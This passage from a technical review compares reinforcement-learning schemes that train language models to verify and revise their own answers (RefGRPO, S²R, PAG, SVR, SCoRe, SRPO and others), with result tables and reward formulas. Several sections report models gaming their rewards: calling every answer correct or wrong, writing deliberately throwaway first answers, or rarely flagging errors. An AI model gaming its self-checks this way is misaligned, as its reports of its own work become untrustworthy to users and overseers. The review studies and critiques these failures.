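Here a is the answer accuracy and o is the share of "correct" verdicts that are mistaken. Error recall is f · (1 − u) / (1 − a). Averaging the results over the five tests leaves the largest model's estimate at 6% and lowers the other two to 11% and 28%. The method also gives 26% for the outcome-only Qwen model in single-turn tests, where Zhu reports 26.3%.

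| Model and setting | Error recall, outcome-only | Error recall, RefGRPO | Right answers flagged, outcome-only | Right answers flagged, RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, single-turn | 46% | 40% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 3B, single-turn | 26% | 28% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3B, multi-turn | 18% | 11% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 7B, multi-turn | 14% | 6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

RefGRPO nearly eliminated the Qwen models' false alarms, but in three of the four comparisons the agents also caught fewer errors. The share of errors caught by the 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than half. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 55% to 53%, barely above the 50% it would score by always giving the same verdict. Balanced accuracy improved only for the Qwen model in single-turn tests, from about 62% to 64%.

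The reward may encourage this. If an answer has a probability p of being right, saying "correct" gets the bonus with probability p, so flagging the answer as wrong gives a higher expected bonus only when p is below one half. An agent that gets three quarters of its queries right will seldom see a result bad enough to put p that low. LaSeR removes this bias towards the more common verdict by weighting right and wrong solutions, but RefGRPO has nothing similar.

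Errors are also harder to detect in multi-turn tests, because an agent that sees an error message can repair the query before its last verdict. The errors that remain are more likely to look like successes. That could explain why error recall is lower in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones, but not why it fell from 14% to 6% in the same multi-turn tests.

Some of the answers counted as missed errors may be correct. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026; a different Zhu) had SQL experts review an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the experts found faults in 52.8% of its examples. In one, the question concerns enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. After the experts corrected 100 examples from the full development set, one agent's accuracy on them rose from 62% to 81%. So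 on BIRD, an agent can correctly judge its answer to be right and still lose the bonus. The audit didn't cover the Spider sets that Zhu used, where the estimated error recall of the 7-billion-parameter model is even lower, at 4% to 6%.

A model that gives every attempt the same verdict can't raise its accuracy by using those verdicts to choose among attempts. Zhu sampled eight queries per question from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged the accuracy of those it called correct, scoring a question 0 if it approved none. This selection raised accuracy by 1.6 points for RefGRPO and 0.6 for outcome-only training in single-turn tests, and by 1.1 and 0.9 points in multi-turn tests. RefGRPO's verdicts therefore help slightly to separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question. On BIRD, however, the outcome-only model gained more from selection in both settings.

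### Dropping the bonus

Zhu dropped the bonus late in training so that training could focus on answering. The ablation used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in multi-turn tests.

| Bonus | Right answers | True verdicts | Lead over always saying "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 75.8% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 throughout | 72.5% | 76.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.2 throughout | 71.5% | 77.4% | 5.9 |
| 0.1, then none | 72.9% | 76.3% | 3.4 |

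A larger permanent bonus improved the verdicts, but at 0.2 it lowered answer accuracy by a point. The run that dropped the bonus had the most accurate answers, but its lead over the constant verdict was only slightly larger than that of the model that never had a bonus. Its share of mistaken flags stayed low. In single-turn tests, a permanent bonus of 0.1 gave an error recall of 30.2%, and dropping the bonus lowered that slightly. A developer who wants an agent to catch errors might therefore prefer to keep the bonus, even if the answers are somewhat less accurate.

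### Training on the agent's own verdicts

If an agent's verdicts are good enough, they could replace the outcome verifier when no answer key is available. Zhu tested this with checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from partway through single-turn training. He trained them for two more passes with the agent's own verdict as the only reward. The update skipped the words of the verdict, so the agent couldn't raise its reward by directly learning to write "correct" more often.

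The RefGRPO checkpoint improved from 67.1% to 69.9%, close to the 70.2% from full training with the outcome verifier. The outcome-only checkpoint improved only from 68.3% to 68.8%. It soon approved nearly every query, so the rewards within most groups were identical and provided almost no training signal. The RefGRPO checkpoint kept approving about 83% of queries, so its rewards still varied. It improved on all five tests, but almost half of the average gain came from a 6.3-point improvement on BIRD.

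This result shows that a fairly modest ability to detect errors can provide a useful training signal. But the agent had learned that ability from an outcome verifier, and Zhu ran the experiment only in the setting where error recall was highest among the Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter multi-turn agent flags so few answers that most of its groups would probably contain no flag and so provide no training signal.

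In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained agents on their own judgments, but kept the environment's reward as well. Their agent plays text games and, after each attempt, rates every action as useful or not. Without correction, these ratings were biased. Models approved 81% of the commands that merely list what the player is carrying, and after training on such ratings, agents used that command for 24% of all actions. Yao and colleagues therefore added a reward for keeping the overall rating close to the score the agent had earned. Across three models and three sets of tasks, average success on the final tests was 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than with uncorrected ratings.

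### Predictions made before the result

RefGRPO's agent has seen the database's reply when it gives its verdict. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, a different Zhang from the one in the previous section, instead asked for a prediction from the action alone, before any feedback on it. The same model answers a second prompt about whether its action will succeed. A true prediction earns no bonus. When the prediction is wrong, the method gives the rollout more weight in training:

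loss = (1 + α · ξ) · ordinary loss

ξ is 1 if the prediction and the outcome disagree and 0 otherwise, and α is normally 1, which doubles the weight. Training never rewards the prediction itself, so it can improve only because it comes from the same network as the action.

By the end of ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model failed on about 34% of the science questions where it predicted success. The extra weight lowered this rate to 24%, or 21% with α at 0.5. Giving the extra weight to random rollouts left the rate at 33%, while giving it to every failure lowered it to 25%, so most of the effect came from stressing failures. Random weighting also raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 65.4%, about as much as the method did, so it is doubtful that the predictions caused the accuracy gain.

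The model rarely predicted failure on these questions. If it had always predicted success, its share of false predictions would have equalled its failure rate. Much of the apparent improvement in self-knowledge may therefore only reflect the model solving more of its training problems.

The opposite weakness appeared on a multi-turn assistant task. With α at 2, only 2.5% of predicted successes failed, the lowest figure for that training method. But Zhang and colleagues found that the model had begun to predict failure almost every time, and its predictions were less accurate overall than with α at 1 (84.0% against 87.8%). An agent can make fewer false predictions of success by rarely predicting success, just as RefGRPO's agent can raise fewer mistaken flags by rarely flagging.

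Difficulty can also stand in for self-knowledge. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter agent state at every step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. If c is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the prediction is

1 − (c − Y)²

The agent does best by stating its true chance of success. On recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, Hathidara measured how often a step from a successful attempt got a higher confidence than one from a failed attempt. Guessing would give 50%. Training raised the figures from near 50% to 68%, 72% and 85%, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 79%, 86% and 80%.

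When the agent acted for itself on the household tasks, it learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. RefGRPO depends on the second ability because it compares attempts at the same question. An agent that flags a question only because it looks hard will flag all eight attempts, so the bonus cancels out.

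## Verdicts that decide whether the model tries again

In most of the methods so far, a verdict could change the model's reward or the weight of a vote, but not the answer. In S²R, PAG and SVR, the model tries again if it judges its answer wrong and stops if it judges it correct. A missed error therefore leaves a wrong final answer, and a false alarm makes the model redo a correct answer, which it may then get wrong.

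Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that another attempt fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Trying again raises expected accuracy only if

(1 − p) · f > p · d

In the experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, a second pass fixed about 23% of wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of right ones, so it helped only on answers that were more likely wrong than right. A model that fixes wrong answers at three times the rate it spoils right ones should try again whenever its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. A plain verdict reward doesn't depend on either rate, and always favors calling an answer wrong when its chance of being right is below 50%.

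### Solving and checking in one response

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between attempting a problem and checking the attempt within a single response. The model tries again after a verdict of "incorrect" and ends the response after "correct".

Models don't reliably write in this pattern unprompted, so the first stage is fine-tuning on examples of it. Ma and colleagues sampled five responses to each problem in the MATH training set. The less often a model solved a problem, the more attempts they included in the example for that problem, up to four. All the attempts except the last were the model's own wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any with a false verdict. This produced 3,111 examples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,366 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 4,614 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training loss covered only the checks and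 the final, correct solution, so the models didn't learn to imitate the wrong attempts.

GPT-4 had instructions to verify each answer without solving the problem again. Most language models check by re-solving the problem and comparing answers. A confirming check instead examines the given answer from another direction, for example by reasoning backwards from it. The table compares the two kinds of check on the models' first answers to MATH-500.

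| Model | Right answers accepted, re-solving | Error recall, re-solving | Right answers accepted, confirming | Error recall, confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 67.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 90.2% | 67.4% | 76.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% | 56.7% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Ma and colleagues chose confirming checks because re-solving checks tend to approve answers. Confirming checks catch more errors but also reject more right answers. Their balanced accuracy is 0.6 points higher than that of re-solving checks for Llama, 1.5 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math, and 5.7 points lower for Qwen2. If 80% of Qwen2.5-Math's first answers are right, switching to confirming checks catches about 23 more errors per 1,000 answers and wrongly rejects about 67 more right answers. The switch improves accuracy only if f is at least about three times d.

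The confirming checks also seem to get worse as a response goes on. Over all attempts, their verdicts were right 65.7%, 58.3% and 61.6% of the time for the three models. Each figure is lower than both of that model's figures for first answers, so the checks on later attempts must have been considerably less accurate. The model makes later attempts only on problems where it has already rejected an answer, and those problems are probably harder.

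### Rewarding each step or only the last answer

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues tried two rewards. The step-level reward gives each attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The outcome-level reward gives the whole response +1 if its last answer is right and −1 otherwise.

With the step-level reward, training compares steps that have the same reward history, so a check on a wrong first answer is compared only with other checks on wrong first answers. If two of six such checks reject the answer, the mean reward is −0.33, so the rejections get an advantage of +1.33 and the approvals −0.67, leaving aside a small penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. S²R thus gives the verdict its own advantage, whereas RefGRPO gives it the same advantage as the query, which makes the advantage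 of an honest verdict on a failed query negative in most groups.

The outcome-level reward doesn't score verdicts directly, but it still depends on them. If the model approves a wrong answer, the response ends with a reward of −1, whereas rejecting the answer lets it try again for +1. The model can therefore learn to catch errors even when only the outcome is rewarded. In tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step-level reward raised overall verdict accuracy more, while the outcome-level reward consistently raised error recall. After training with either reward, the model corrected more of its wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

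The next table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems. The last column is for the same base models fine-tuned on an equal number of long solutions written by QwQ, without reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Step-level reward | Outcome-level reward | Fine-tuned on QwQ's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 39.5% |
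| Qwen2-7B | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 58.4% |

All three models improved, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost 24 points from fine-tuning alone, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. But fine-tuning on QwQ's solutions did nearly as well, and the developer's instruction-tuned version of the model averages 59.9%, so most of this gain doesn't depend on learning to check. Llama gained almost nothing from fine-tuning.

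Reinforcement learning then added between 1.5 and 3.6 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the outcome-level reward is generally better and that the step-level reward may suit weaker base models. The results support this only weakly. Llama and Qwen2-7B were about equally weak at the start, yet Llama did better with the outcome-level reward. On AMC, the outcome-level reward beat the step-level one by 7.5 points for all three models, a difference of three problems out of 40. Without AMC, the step-level reward is ahead by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.4 for Qwen2-7B, and behind by 1.2 for Llama.

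Ma and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning on a model that writes no checks, so it's hard to tell how much the checks contributed. The closest comparison is SimpleRL, another project's reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 82.4% on MATH-500, two points below S²R with the outcome-level reward, but it was trained on different data.

### Trying again only after "wrong"

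*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) spreads the same cycle over a conversation. The model answers a problem, then receives a fixed prompt to check its solution step by step and end by stating whether the answer is correct or wrong. It receives another prompt, for a new solution, only if its verdict is "wrong". PAG stands for Policy as Generative Verifier, because the same model solves the problems and writes the checks. In most experiments, the model gets at most two attempts.

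PAG aims to prevent collapse, in which a model that has to answer every problem twice soon learns through reinforcement learning to repeat its first answer with small changes in wording. Repetition makes sense when most first answers are right, because a rewrite can then spoil more answers than it fixes. SCoRe, an earlier method that always makes a second attempt, counters collapse with an extra training stage. PAG doesn't need this stage because the model tries again only when it has just judged its first answer wrong.

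A right answer earns a reward of 1, as does a correct verdict, and wrong ones earn 0. A second attempt also earns a revision reward equal to its score minus the first attempt's score. Going from wrong to right therefore earns 2 in total, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. Jiang and colleagues train each part of the conversation only on its own reward, so the verdict gets no credit for what happens afterwards. They also normalize the advantages of solutions and checks separately.

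The rewards had to stay separate, because when later rewards also counted toward the verdict, the model began calling every answer wrong. Even without the revision reward, always saying "wrong" loses reward only when the second attempt replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Approving a right answer earns 1, and so does rejecting it and then repeating it, with 0 for the verdict and 1 for the second attempt. Approving a wrong answer earns 0, while rejecting it earns at least 1.

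Rewarding only the last message led the model to call every answer correct and concentrate on getting its first answer right, so it never revised anything. According to Jiang and colleagues, removing only the reward for the first answer encouraged the model to write a throwaway answer, call it wrong, and solve the problem on the second attempt. But they also report that error recall fell to zero in this run, which conflicts with their explanation because it would mean that the model had stopped calling wrong answers wrong.

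### PAG against always revising

The table shows accuracy before and after the second attempt. The results for the two smaller Qwen and Llama models are for MATH-500, and the last column averages MATH-500, Minerva and two years of AIME. Each figure averages 32 samples per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
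| Always two attempts | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

PAG's final answers are 1.2 to 1.4 points more accurate than those of a baseline trained always to revise. For Llama, the advantage comes entirely from better first answers, since the second attempt added 1.6 points under PAG and 2.1 under the baseline. PAG also writes up to three messages per problem, while the baseline writes two. With a third attempt, the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline reached 64.5%, which cut PAG's lead to 0.7 points. PAG still uses less text because it skips the second attempt when it approves the first answer.

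The verdicts improved far more than the answers. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 94.2% of its right answers and caught 76.4% of its wrong ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 91.2% and caught 65.8%. Their verdict accuracies were 90.7% and 81.7%, about 10 and 20 points higher than they would have been if the verdict were always "correct". By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained to verify its own answers caught only about 27% of its errors on the same problems. The untrained models are a poor baseline for verdicts. Their balanced accuracies were only about 36% and 29%, below the 50% of a constant verdict, probably because they often failed to give a valid verdict.

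The judging ability also carried over to other models' solutions. On a public test of judging mathematical solutions, the larger PAG model scored 86.6%, compared with 83.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% when trained only to judge fresh solutions and 78.5% with full PAG, so nearly all of the improvement in judging came from the verdict reward rather than the revision step.

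The 7-billion-parameter model is much better at detecting wrong answers than at correcting them. Out of 1,000 MATH-500 answers, it gets about 803 right at first and 197 wrong. It catches about 150 of the errors, an error recall of 76%, and wrongly rejects about 47 right answers. The second attempts raise accuracy by only 2.0 points, a net gain of 20 right answers. If all 47 wrongly rejected answers stayed right, the second attempts fixed only 20 of the 150 caught errors, or 13%. Even if all 47 became wrong, they fixed 67, or 45%.

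### A verdict with a stated confidence

*SVR* (Self-Verifying Refinement), by Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), lets the model try up to ten times. This team is separate from the two Chen groups in earlier sections. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a confidence from 0 to 1 that the answer is right. It stops when the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise it gets a new prompt containing the problem, its last solution and its own verdict. The model doesn't write a separate check after the answer, so any real checking has to happen in the reasoning.

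During training, every response runs for exactly three turns, and the reward is averaged over them. In the table, c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Term | Coefficient | Amount at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 1 for a right answer, falling to 0.5 as the response gets longer |
| Calibration | 0.5 | 1 − (c − y)² |
| Overconfidence | −0.8 | c, if the model calls a wrong answer correct |
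| Error detection | 0.2 | 1, if the model calls a wrong answer incorrect |
| Readiness to stop | 0.3 | c, if the model calls a right answer correct |
| Format | 0.4 | Up to 1 for the answer's format, plus 1 for a parseable self-check, 0 for a malformed one or −1 for none |

From the second turn on, the model also gets 0.3 for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, −0.3 for staying wrong, and −0.8 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A response that reaches the length limit loses 0.5 and gets none of the calibration, overconfidence, detection or readiness terms.

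The overconfidence and readiness terms change what the model should say about its confidence. With the calibration term alone, the best confidence to state for an answer with chance p of being right is p itself. If the model calls the answer correct, adding the other two terms moves the best value to

c = 2.1p − 0.8

cut off at 0 and 1. An answer with a 90% chance of being right should then get a confidence of 1, and one with a 60% chance should get 0.46. The reward thus favors exaggeration in both directions, which makes the confidence a better stopping signal but a worse probability. A model that followed this formula exactly would reach the 0.85 threshold when p is about 79%. Without the readiness term it would need about 92%, and without the overconfidence penalty only 65%.

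Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model that each lacked one of these terms, and the results fit the calculation. On GSM8K, the full model got about 80% of its first answers right, and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It met the 79% requirement and stopped early, before the tenth turn, on every problem. Without the readiness term, it stopped early on only half of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 48.6% as it kept rewriting right answers. Without the overconfidence penalty, the share of CountDown puzzles on which it stopped early with a wrong answer rose from 5.8% to 25.1%.

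Training updates the model only on the text of the third turn but computes the advantage from the rewards of all three turns, which weakens the link between the verdict and its reward. The third turn can't affect the first two, so the earlier rewards mostly add noise to its training. The first verdict, which determines whether the model stops immediately, improves only because the same network writes every turn.

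### Accuracy and compute

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B separately on CountDown, GSM8K and MATH, and tested on seven problem sets. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Turns or samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 42.0% |
| GRPO | 1 | 42.7% |
| Best other multi-turn method | 10 | 48.8% |
| Multi-turn, told after each answer whether it is right | 10 | 51.9% |
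| GRPO with majority voting | 5 | 52.9% |
| GRPO with majority voting | 10 | 56.4% |
| SVR | 2.99 on average | 56.3% |

SVR matches a ten-way vote with about half the tokens, 8,560 per problem compared with 17,500. It uses 70% fewer turns than methods that always run for ten turns. Three training runs with different random seeds averaged 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

Most of the advantage over the fixed ten turns comes from stopping. When Chen and colleagues forced the same trained model to continue, its average accuracy fell from 44.9% after one turn to 40.5% after two, and was 45.0% after ten. On GSM8K, it gave a right answer at least once in ten turns on 92.5% of problems, but only 73.6% of its tenth answers were right. The comparison with the model that is told whether each answer is right therefore favors SVR, because that model has to continue for all ten turns when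 it could have stopped at the first right answer.

The tests don't include the untrained model running in the same loop, with the same prompts and stopping rule. This omission is important because ordinary GRPO training improved the model by only 0.7 points. The loop also lets the model start again after hitting the length limit, which a single attempt can't do. Some of the 14-point gain over the untrained model may therefore come from the loop and its prompts rather than from the rewards.

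SVR still misses many errors. On average it stopped early with a wrong answer on 29.9% of problems, and these cases account for about two thirds of its wrong final answers. Its confidence was most informative on CountDown, where checking is easy. A right answer there got a higher confidence than a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 54% on Minerva and 50.5% on GSM8K, barely better than chance.

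### Presence and accuracy in the SVR ablations

SVR's format term includes a bonus for writing a self-check. A parseable self-check raises the reward by 0.8 per turn compared with none, whatever the verdict. Calling a right answer correct with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.765 from the four terms that depend on the verdict or confidence, about as much as the model gets for writing any parseable self-check.

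The ablations don't fully separate the effect of rewarding accurate self-checks from the effect of rewarding their presence. When Chen and colleagues removed all four verdict and confidence terms, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 52.8%. That run kept the format term, so the 3.5-point difference estimates what rewarding accurate self-checks adds when the model is already rewarded for writing them. No run removed the format term, so its effect is unknown, and so is the effect of the accuracy terms without it.

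The format term may have had little effect, because the prompt already requires a self-check and a bonus that every response earns cancels out. Two more runs would settle this, one with the accuracy terms but no format reward for self-checks and one with neither.

Even the 3.5-point difference is uncertain. About 60% of it comes from AIME and AMC, where the differences are three problems out of 30 and two out of 40. The average difference on the other five sets is 2.0 points. Removing the terms barely changed the stopping errors, which rose from 29.9% to 30.2% of problems.

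The results at different stopping thresholds are another reason for caution. If a model writes the same text each time, raising the threshold can't make it stop sooner. Yet the average number of turns fell from 2.99 to 2.85 when the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.65, so the model's text must have varied between runs. At the nine thresholds other than 0.85, the fully trained model averaged 53.4%, only 0.6 points above the model trained without the accuracy terms. The fully trained model's two extra training seeds scored 55.1% and 55.5%, which supports a larger effect, but the ablations have no extra seeds.

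### One wrong answer and one right answer

Two examples from Jiang and colleagues show how a verdict can affect the final answer. The first problem is to find the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. The PAG model answers 6 because it takes the remainder of 64 to be 10 instead of 9. Asked to check, it works the problem out again, gets 9, and concludes that its first answer is wrong. It then solves the problem once more and correctly answers 9. It never identifies the faulty step, although the prompt asked it to. This is a re-solving check, and the model had already found the right answer before its second attempt began.

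The second problem is to find the perimeter of a hexagon made from six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. The model divides 21 by 3, multiplies by 6 and answers 42. Its check repeats both steps and approves the answer.

The table shows the reward each of the three schemes gives for the verdict on both answers, and what the model would have earned with the opposite verdict. The S²R column uses the step-level reward. The SVR column adds up the four verdict and confidence terms, with a confidence of 0.9 for "correct" and 0.1 for "incorrect".

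| First answer and verdict | Next step | S²R | PAG | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong), called wrong | New attempt | +1 | 1 | +0.695 |
| 6 (wrong), called correct | Stop with 6 | −1 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 42 (right), called correct | Stop with 42 | +1 | 1 | +0.765 |
| 42 (right), called wrong | New attempt | −1 | 0 | +0.095 |

A missed error and a false alarm each lower the verdict's reward by 2 in S²R and by 1 in PAG. In SVR, a missed error lowers it by 1.32 and a false alarm by 0.67. Penalizing missed errors more makes sense if a false alarm usually only wastes time, as when the model tries the hexagon problem again and gets 42 again. It makes less sense for a model that often changes right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, SVR's accuracy fell by 11.6 points when every answer had to go through a second turn.

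The schemes also differ in what happens after the verdict. If the model approves 6, S²R and PAG stop. SVR stops only if the confidence is at least 0.85. Below that, SVR prompts the model to work through the most error-prone step again, which gives it another chance to find the mistake about 64. If the model wrongly rejects 42 and then answers 42 again, S²R's outcome-level reward is still +1, so training doesn't penalize the false alarm. If the model changes 42 to something else, the second attempt gets −1 in PAG and loses 0.8 in SVR, and an S²R response that ends there gets −1.

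For the 7-billion-parameter PAG model, neither kind of false verdict accounts for most of the remaining errors. About 177 of every 1,000 answers to MATH-500 were still wrong at the end. The model had approved about 46 of these at the first check, and at most 47 began as right answers that it rejected and replaced with wrong ones. The rest, between 83 and 130, were errors that it caught but failed to fix.

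## Rewards for revisions that correct the answer

The PAG model failed to fix most of the errors it caught, and rewarding only correct verdicts does not address that problem. PAG also used a revision reward, but rewarding improvement between attempts is an older idea.

### SCoRe's bonus for improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed prompt saying there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The prompt is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the model doesn't write a verdict on that answer.

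Without training in self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of both attempts but not the difference between them, because the model came to repeat its first answer, a collapse that PAG was later designed to prevent. Kumar and colleagues explain that repeating a right first answer can earn as much reward on the training problems as correcting a wrong one, so the reward doesn't favour learning to correct mistakes.

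SCoRe has two training stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and strongly penalizes any change in how the model writes its first attempt. The first answers therefore keep their usual errors, and the model can earn more only by improving on them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second one:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α should ideally be larger than 1. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) used α = 10 when it retrained SCoRe as a baseline. With that value, fixing a wrong answer adds 10 and spoiling a right one subtracts 10.

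The last two columns below are shares of all 500 problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that SCoRe improved the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A prompt that hints at an error had led the untrained model to change many right answers, and SCoRe mainly taught it to leave them alone.

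A more demanding baseline is the same model trained to answer only once, which scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems. SCoRe reached 62.6% without the bonus and 61.4% without the first stage, so each part seems to help, though these are single runs on 500 problems.

Fixes contributed more in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. The share of problems it fixed on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and final accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Correction also combined well with voting on MATH-500. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

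### Rewarding only the reflection

SCoRe rewards the thinking that found an error and the rewritten solution together. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) separates them. When an outcome verifier marks an attempt as failed, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with that explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces the explanation. The method sets the advantage of every other token to zero, so training never directly reinforces either answer.

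The experiments tested the method on CountDown and on function calling, in which a model must choose a software tool and fill in its parameters correctly. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and training used only tasks that the model had failed at least once. The fix rates below are the share of failed first attempts that succeeded on the second, calculated from the published accuracies.

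| Model and task | First attempt, before training | First attempt, after | Fix rate, before | Fix rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, function calling | 66.4% | 72.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calling | 64.9% | 68.7% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CountDown | 6.0% | 34.9% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CountDown | 31.7% | 41.6% | 9% | 15% |

The fix rate rose in all ten combinations of model and task. The increase is more impressive because the remaining failures are probably harder than the ones the untrained model faced. But unlike SCoRe's models, these retried only after the verifier had reported a failure, even in the tests, so they never had to detect an error and could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This setup is realistic for CountDown, since anyone can check whether an equation reaches the target. For function calling, however, the verifier compared the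 output with a reference answer that a real user wouldn't have.

First attempts improved too, although training had rewarded only the reflections. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect helps the model's reasoning in general. Alternatively, some reflections may work out the solution, so that rewarding them also trains the model to solve the task. Reflections became shorter, clearer and more general after training, which is some evidence against this second explanation. Comparison with a model trained on the same tasks with ordinary outcome rewards would help to show how much the reflections matter, but the main results don't include one.

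With two attempts each, the trained Qwen2-7B scored 77.3% on function calling, compared with 76.6% for a model ten times its size that had not been trained on the task.

### Two payoff tables

Later schemes set a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes of a revision. *SRPO*, from June 2025, trains models that answer questions about images, such as geometry diagrams and charts. Every response contains a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. *M3-AD*, from March 2026, trains models to spot defects, such as a bent pin on an electronic component, in photographs of industrial products. Its models may skip the reflection.

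| First answer and final answer | *SRPO* | *M3-AD* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +0.5 | +1 |
| Right, then right | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right, then wrong | −0.25 | −1 |
| No reflection | Not covered | 0 |

The two tables score a reflection that confirms a right answer differently. Under *SRPO* it earns 0.25, plus a presence bonus of 0.25 for having the proper tags, even if it is empty. Under *M3-AD* the same reflection loses 0.5, so a model does better by not reflecting when its answer is probably right. Even if its reflections always led to the right answer, it would earn more from this table by reflecting only when its first answer had more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

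*M3-AD* mostly concerns the yes-or-no question of whether a product is defective. A model that recognizes a wrong answer has also fixed it, because only one other answer remains. Its fix rate therefore equals its error recall, and the revision reward is close to a verdict reward with a penalty for checking.

*SRPO* first fine-tunes the model on about 10,000 examples. In each one, a larger model was given the right answer and wrote a reflection on the smaller model's attempt. About 70% of those attempts were wrong. The reinforcement learning that follows also rewards a correct first solution, proper formatting and a suitable length. The table shows average accuracy over five tests for a 7-billion-parameter model.

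| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| GRPO | 49.8% |
| GRPO with two solutions in a row | 50.3% |
| *SRPO* without fine-tuning on reflections | 51.2% |
| *SRPO* without the revision payoffs | 52.0% |
| *SRPO* | 53.5% |

Removing the revision rewards lowers the score by 1.5 points, which is less than half of *SRPO*'s lead over GRPO. Even that drop is hard to interpret, because *SRPO*'s ordinary accuracy reward applies only to the first solution, so the run without revision rewards had no reward for a correct final answer. A run that rewarded the final answer in the usual way, with no extra reward for fixing a wrong answer, would show whether rewarding the change in correctness adds anything.

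The run with two solutions in a row is a partial test. It used a reward modelled on the revision payoffs but had no reflection between the solutions. It gained only half a point over GRPO, which suggests the payoffs do little without reflections. *SRPO*, however, presents the result as evidence for combining the payoffs with its fine-tuning.

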